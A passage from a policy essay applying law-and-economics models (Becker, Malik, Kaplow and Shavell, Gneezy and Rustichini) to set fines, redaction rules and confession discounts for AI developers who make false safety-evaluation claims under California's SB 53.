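As penalties for false statements rise, a company's lawyers will look harder for wording that nobody could prove false. If such wording halved the sanction rate s, from 0.5 to 0.25, p would fall from 18.5% to 9.25% and the required fine would double to about $2.2 billion. Raising the fine to compensate would give the lawyers more reason to cut detail.

Redaction has the same effect. In the text published by AGORA, SB 53 makes developers justify their redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer can therefore claim that even the explanation is too sensitive to publish, and the act doesn't assign anyone to check that claim.

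More redaction can be legitimate, because a model that can provide more information about weapons gives its developer more to hide. A regulator should look at what is redacted. A developer can keep instructions for making nerve gas secret without hiding the start and end dates of an evaluation. If it starts redacting dates, durations and staff numbers after the fine goes up, it is probably protecting itself.

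An independent reviewer could read the full text and report whether the redactions change its meaning. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's revised policy, an outside reviewer will assess whether redactions materially alter a risk report's conclusions, but only if Anthropic has redacted the report significantly and the model is far more capable than today's. A legislature could require the same review for every large developer now. But one more person would then see dangerous details, and the developer would have to trust that person's security.

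Developers should also have to keep the unredacted text for longer than the five years SB 53 requires, since Volkswagen's deception lasted about six. Storing it for ten years would cost little, and the main drawback would be the risk that somebody steals it.

### Spending on concealment

A developer that falsely claims to have run an evaluation can make the lie harder to detect by running a meaningless job on its computers for 20 days, keeping the decision to skip the evaluation out of writing, or routing every discussion through its lawyers so that legal privilege covers it. In environmental regulation, Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms have found ways to make themselves harder to inspect.

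Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added offenders' spending on avoiding detection to the standard model of enforcement. He found that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one, because higher fines make hiding more worthwhile and society gains nothing from the money spent on hiding. This removes part of Becker's case for very large fines and few inspections.

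Suppose the invented developer can spend $60 million on a cover-up that always defeats the auditor. The catch rate falls to zero, and p falls from 18.5% to the 5% that comes from other routes. The cover-up is worth buying if it saves more than it costs:

(0.185 − 0.05) × F > $60 million,

which is true for any fine above $444 million. With a fine of $1.08 billion, lying and covering up costs the developer $60 million plus an expected fine of $54 million, or $114 million in total. The fine no longer deters a lie worth $200 million. To deter it again, the regulator would have to raise the fine to $2.8 billion.

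A fine that high deters this developer, which then tells the truth and spends nothing on concealment. But it backfires on a developer with more to gain from lying. One that stood to gain $500 million would still lie and would now pay for concealment, which would cut its chance of punishment from 18.5% to 5%. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* argues that setting the expected penalty equal to the violator's gain, the rule used throughout these calculations, is not the best policy once violators can spend money on avoiding punishment.

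Making concealment more expensive is usually better than raising the fine. If a developer had to deposit its computing logs with a third party as it produced them, it would have to fake the evaluation in real time instead of altering the logs afterwards. If this raised the cost of a cover-up to $150 million, the original fine of $1.08 billion would be enough again, because that cost plus the expected fine of $54 million is slightly more than the developer gains by lying. But the third party would hold commercially sensitive records, and a leak could hurt an honest developer.

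Surprise inspections also help limit the side effects of heavier penalties. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the fine should be as high as possible when inspections come without warning, but that a lower fine may be better when the inspector announces them. A yearly audit is effectively announced, because the company knows when to expect it. The auditor could keep the yearly schedule and still demand particular records at an hour's notice.

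Missing evidence is the main sign of concealment. An auditor should ask whether the company has shortened the time it keeps logs, or whether safety decisions it used to record in ordinary documents now appear only in letters to lawyers. A legislature could let courts treat missing records as proof that the claim was false. That would remove most of the benefit of destroying records, but it would also punish an honest developer whose storage failed.

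### Small lies and large ones

Suppose the developer's computers break down after 15 days of the evaluation. It could report the breakdown, or it could gain $50 million by releasing the model and claiming the full 20 days. Under a flat fine, the penalty would be the same for skipping five days as for skipping all 20, so a developer willing to make the false claim would have little reason to run any of the evaluation.

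The economist George Stigler argued for marginal deterrence in 1970, pointing out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000.

A flat fine that is too low deters small lies but not large ones. With p at 18.5%, a flat fine of $800 million gives an expected penalty of $148 million. The five-day lie then loses the developer $98 million on average, while the 20-day lie gains it $52 million. If auditors keep finding evaluations that never took place and hardly any that stopped a few days early, the penalties may not rise enough with the size of the lie.

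A fine of $54 million per missing day would match the gain from a gap of any length. The fine would be $270 million for the five-day lie and $1.08 billion for the 20-day lie. But auditors will probably miss short gaps more often than long ones. If they caught only 10% of five-day gaps, p would be 9.5%, and the fine for those gaps would have to be about $105 million a day.

SB 53 grades its penalties by severity, but only between zero and $1 million. A higher cap lets fines keep rising for longer, but they still stop at the cap. With a cap of $600 million, a fine of $54 million per skipped day of evaluation reaches the limit after about 11 days, so a developer that has skipped 12 faces no further fine for skipping the rest. Grading fines also gives the two sides another issue to dispute in court. That dispute should be short for evaluations, because days are easy to count, but it would be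 much longer for a claim about "robust monitoring".

### Fines for honest mistakes

Heavier penalties can discourage honest developers from publishing, because a court might wrongly find a true statement false. Suppose publishing a detailed account of an evaluation earns a developer customer trust worth $10 million, and the chance of a mistaken fine is 1%. If the fine is $600 million, publishing costs $6 million on average, so the developer goes ahead. If the fine is $1.08 billion, publishing costs $10.8 million on average, so the developer says nothing. The public then loses a true and useful account, and the regulator loses something it could have checked.

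In 1986 Ivan Png analysed court errors of this kind. A penalty heavy enough to restore deterrence also falls on some innocent people and drives them out of an activity that society wants. Png proposed raising the penalty and subsidizing the activity. A legislature is unlikely to pay AI developers to publish, so it has to reduce the errors instead, which is the main argument for exempting statements made in good faith.

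Suppose the exception cuts the chance of a mistaken fine from 1% to 0.2% but, because liars claim good faith too, also lowers s from 0.5 to 0.4. Then p falls to 14.8%, and the fine has to rise to about $1.35 billion to deter the same lie. An honest developer's expected cost is 0.2% of that, or $2.7 million, a quarter of what it was. But if the exception were so loose that s fell to 0.1, the fine would have to be $5.4 billion, and the honest developer's expected cost would be back at $10.8 million.

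When penalties rise, companies will probably first drop the disclosures that no law requires, such as failed tests and doubts about a method. If system cards shrink to the legal minimum at companies with good records, the regulator should suspect that its penalties are scaring honest companies. Karnofsky similarly expects Anthropic's staff to find it easier to be honest in risk reports when an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to pause. He was writing about consequences that a company imposes on itself, but a fine would presumably also make honesty harder.

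Legislators could also give developers a short period, perhaps 30 days, to correct a statement without penalty. This would help a developer that had misread its own records. It should not cover claims the developer knew were false, because a developer could then sell its model for 20 days on a false claim and avoid the penalty by publishing a correction.

### Fines that look like prices

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 on ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected more than 10 minutes late. Late arrivals rose over the next few weeks to roughly twice their earlier level and stayed there after the centres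 dropped the fine. The other four centres, which never introduced a fine, saw no such change.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the centre would react to lateness, and then inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was mild.

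Because the study is famous, people often apply it too broadly. It tested one very small fine at six centres over a few months, so it doesn't show that a fine of 500 shekels would have failed. The parents also knew the teachers personally, while an AI company's executives will never meet most of the people an untested model might harm.

Evidence from companies mostly suggests that fines reduce violations rather than increase them by acting as a price for breaking the rules. American paper mills broke fewer pollution rules after a regulator fined one of them.

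The second explanation is more worrying for safety claims. Before SB 53, a developer's lawyers couldn't have told its board the worst that could follow from a false safety claim. Now they can cite a maximum fine of $1 million, although other laws may add to it. An engineer who would have refused to sign a false statement might also find it harder to object once the company has budgeted for the fine. A company that pays quickly, changes nothing and offends again is treating the fine as a price.

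If the fine exceeds what a developer gains from a false safety claim, the developer can no longer profit by making the claim and paying the fine. Where a cap keeps fines too low for that, a court can order the developer to stop selling the model until it has run the evaluation, and a prosecutor can insist on a public admission. Companies fight admissions harder than small payments, so the prosecutor will settle fewer cases and spend more on each.

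### Discounts for confessing

Once a developer has lied, the threat of a heavy fine gives it a reason to keep lying. Offering a reduced fine encourages it to confess. The regulator then learns that an untested model is on sale while there is still time to test it.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a discount for self-reporting can save enforcement costs because the authority doesn't have to detect people who report themselves. The discount also replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one, which helps anyone who dislikes risk. The idea was already familiar in practice, and the paper's 1991 draft mentions pending federal sentencing guidelines that would substantially reduce fines for organizations that reported their own violations.

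The draft, Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, sets out the conditions. Call the reduced fine R. A developer that has already lied compares R, which it would certainly pay, with p × F, which it expects to pay if it stays silent. It confesses if R is no larger than p × F. A developer that hasn't yet lied looks ahead and expects to choose whichever is cheaper, so the lie pays if

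G > the smaller of R and p × F.

With p at 18.5% and a full fine of $1.08 billion, staying silent costs the developer $200 million on average. The developer therefore prefers to confess if the reduced fine is below about $200 million, a discount of just over 80%. A discount of that size does not weaken deterrence, because a lie still costs as much as it earns. A larger discount makes it profitable to lie, sell the model for 20 days and then confess.

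| Reduced fine | What the developer does after lying | Average profit from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Stays silent | About zero |
| $200 million | Is indifferent | About zero |
| $100 million | Confesses | $100 million |
| $50 million | Confesses | $150 million |

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best reduced fine equals the expected penalty. A regulator can't set the fine that precisely, because p, the chance of punishment, is uncertain and changes after the lie. If the auditor asks for the computing logs and the developer now puts p at 40%, the expected penalty for staying silent is $432 million, and the developer would rather confess and pay $200 million. If the audit finds nothing, only the other routes to detection remain, p falls to 5%, and the developer won't confess unless the reduced fine is below $54 million. The discount should therefore expire before the audit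 begins, so that developers can't wait for the audit's result before deciding whether to confess.

Employee reports can lead a company to confess sooner. SB 53 requires each large developer to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting danger or violations, and to share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. A board that received a report about the missing evaluation would learn that somebody else knows and raise its estimate of p. If the reduced fine went only to a company that confessed before an employee reached the Attorney General, the board would have to act quickly to get it.

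Disgorgement makes the discount much safer. If a developer that confesses must hand over its $200 million gain as well as R, it can't profit from the lie even when R is zero. Staying silent now has an expected cost of 18.5% of the combined full fine and gain, or $237 million, so the developer does better to confess if R is below $37 million. But the regulator has to measure the gain accurately. If the court recovered only half of it, R would have to be at least $100 million to keep lying unprofitable and below $118 million for developers to confess.

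Confession also makes it certain that customers find out. Suppose the news would cost the developer $100 million in lost business. If it stays silent, it has a 37% chance of that loss, so confessing adds $63 million to its expected loss, and it will confess only if R is no more than about $137 million. The lower R doesn't weaken deterrence, because a developer that lied and then confessed would lose customers as well as pay the fine. A developer that confessed in California would also give New York and Illinois evidence against it, so the three states would need to agree on a joint discount.

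Heavier fines can backfire when combined with discounts for confessing. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model companies that fix prices together and can spend money to avoid detection. In their model, a higher fine can lead the companies to spend more on hiding and overcharge customers by more, but only when the authority also offers leniency to those who confess. A single developer lying about a test has no partner who might betray it, so the result may not apply. But it is still a reason to introduce log deposits at the same time as the discount rather than years later.

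SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it does not reduce the fine for a developer that admits a false statement. Under the present cap, a developer would have no financial reason to confess unless the reduced fine were below $50,000.
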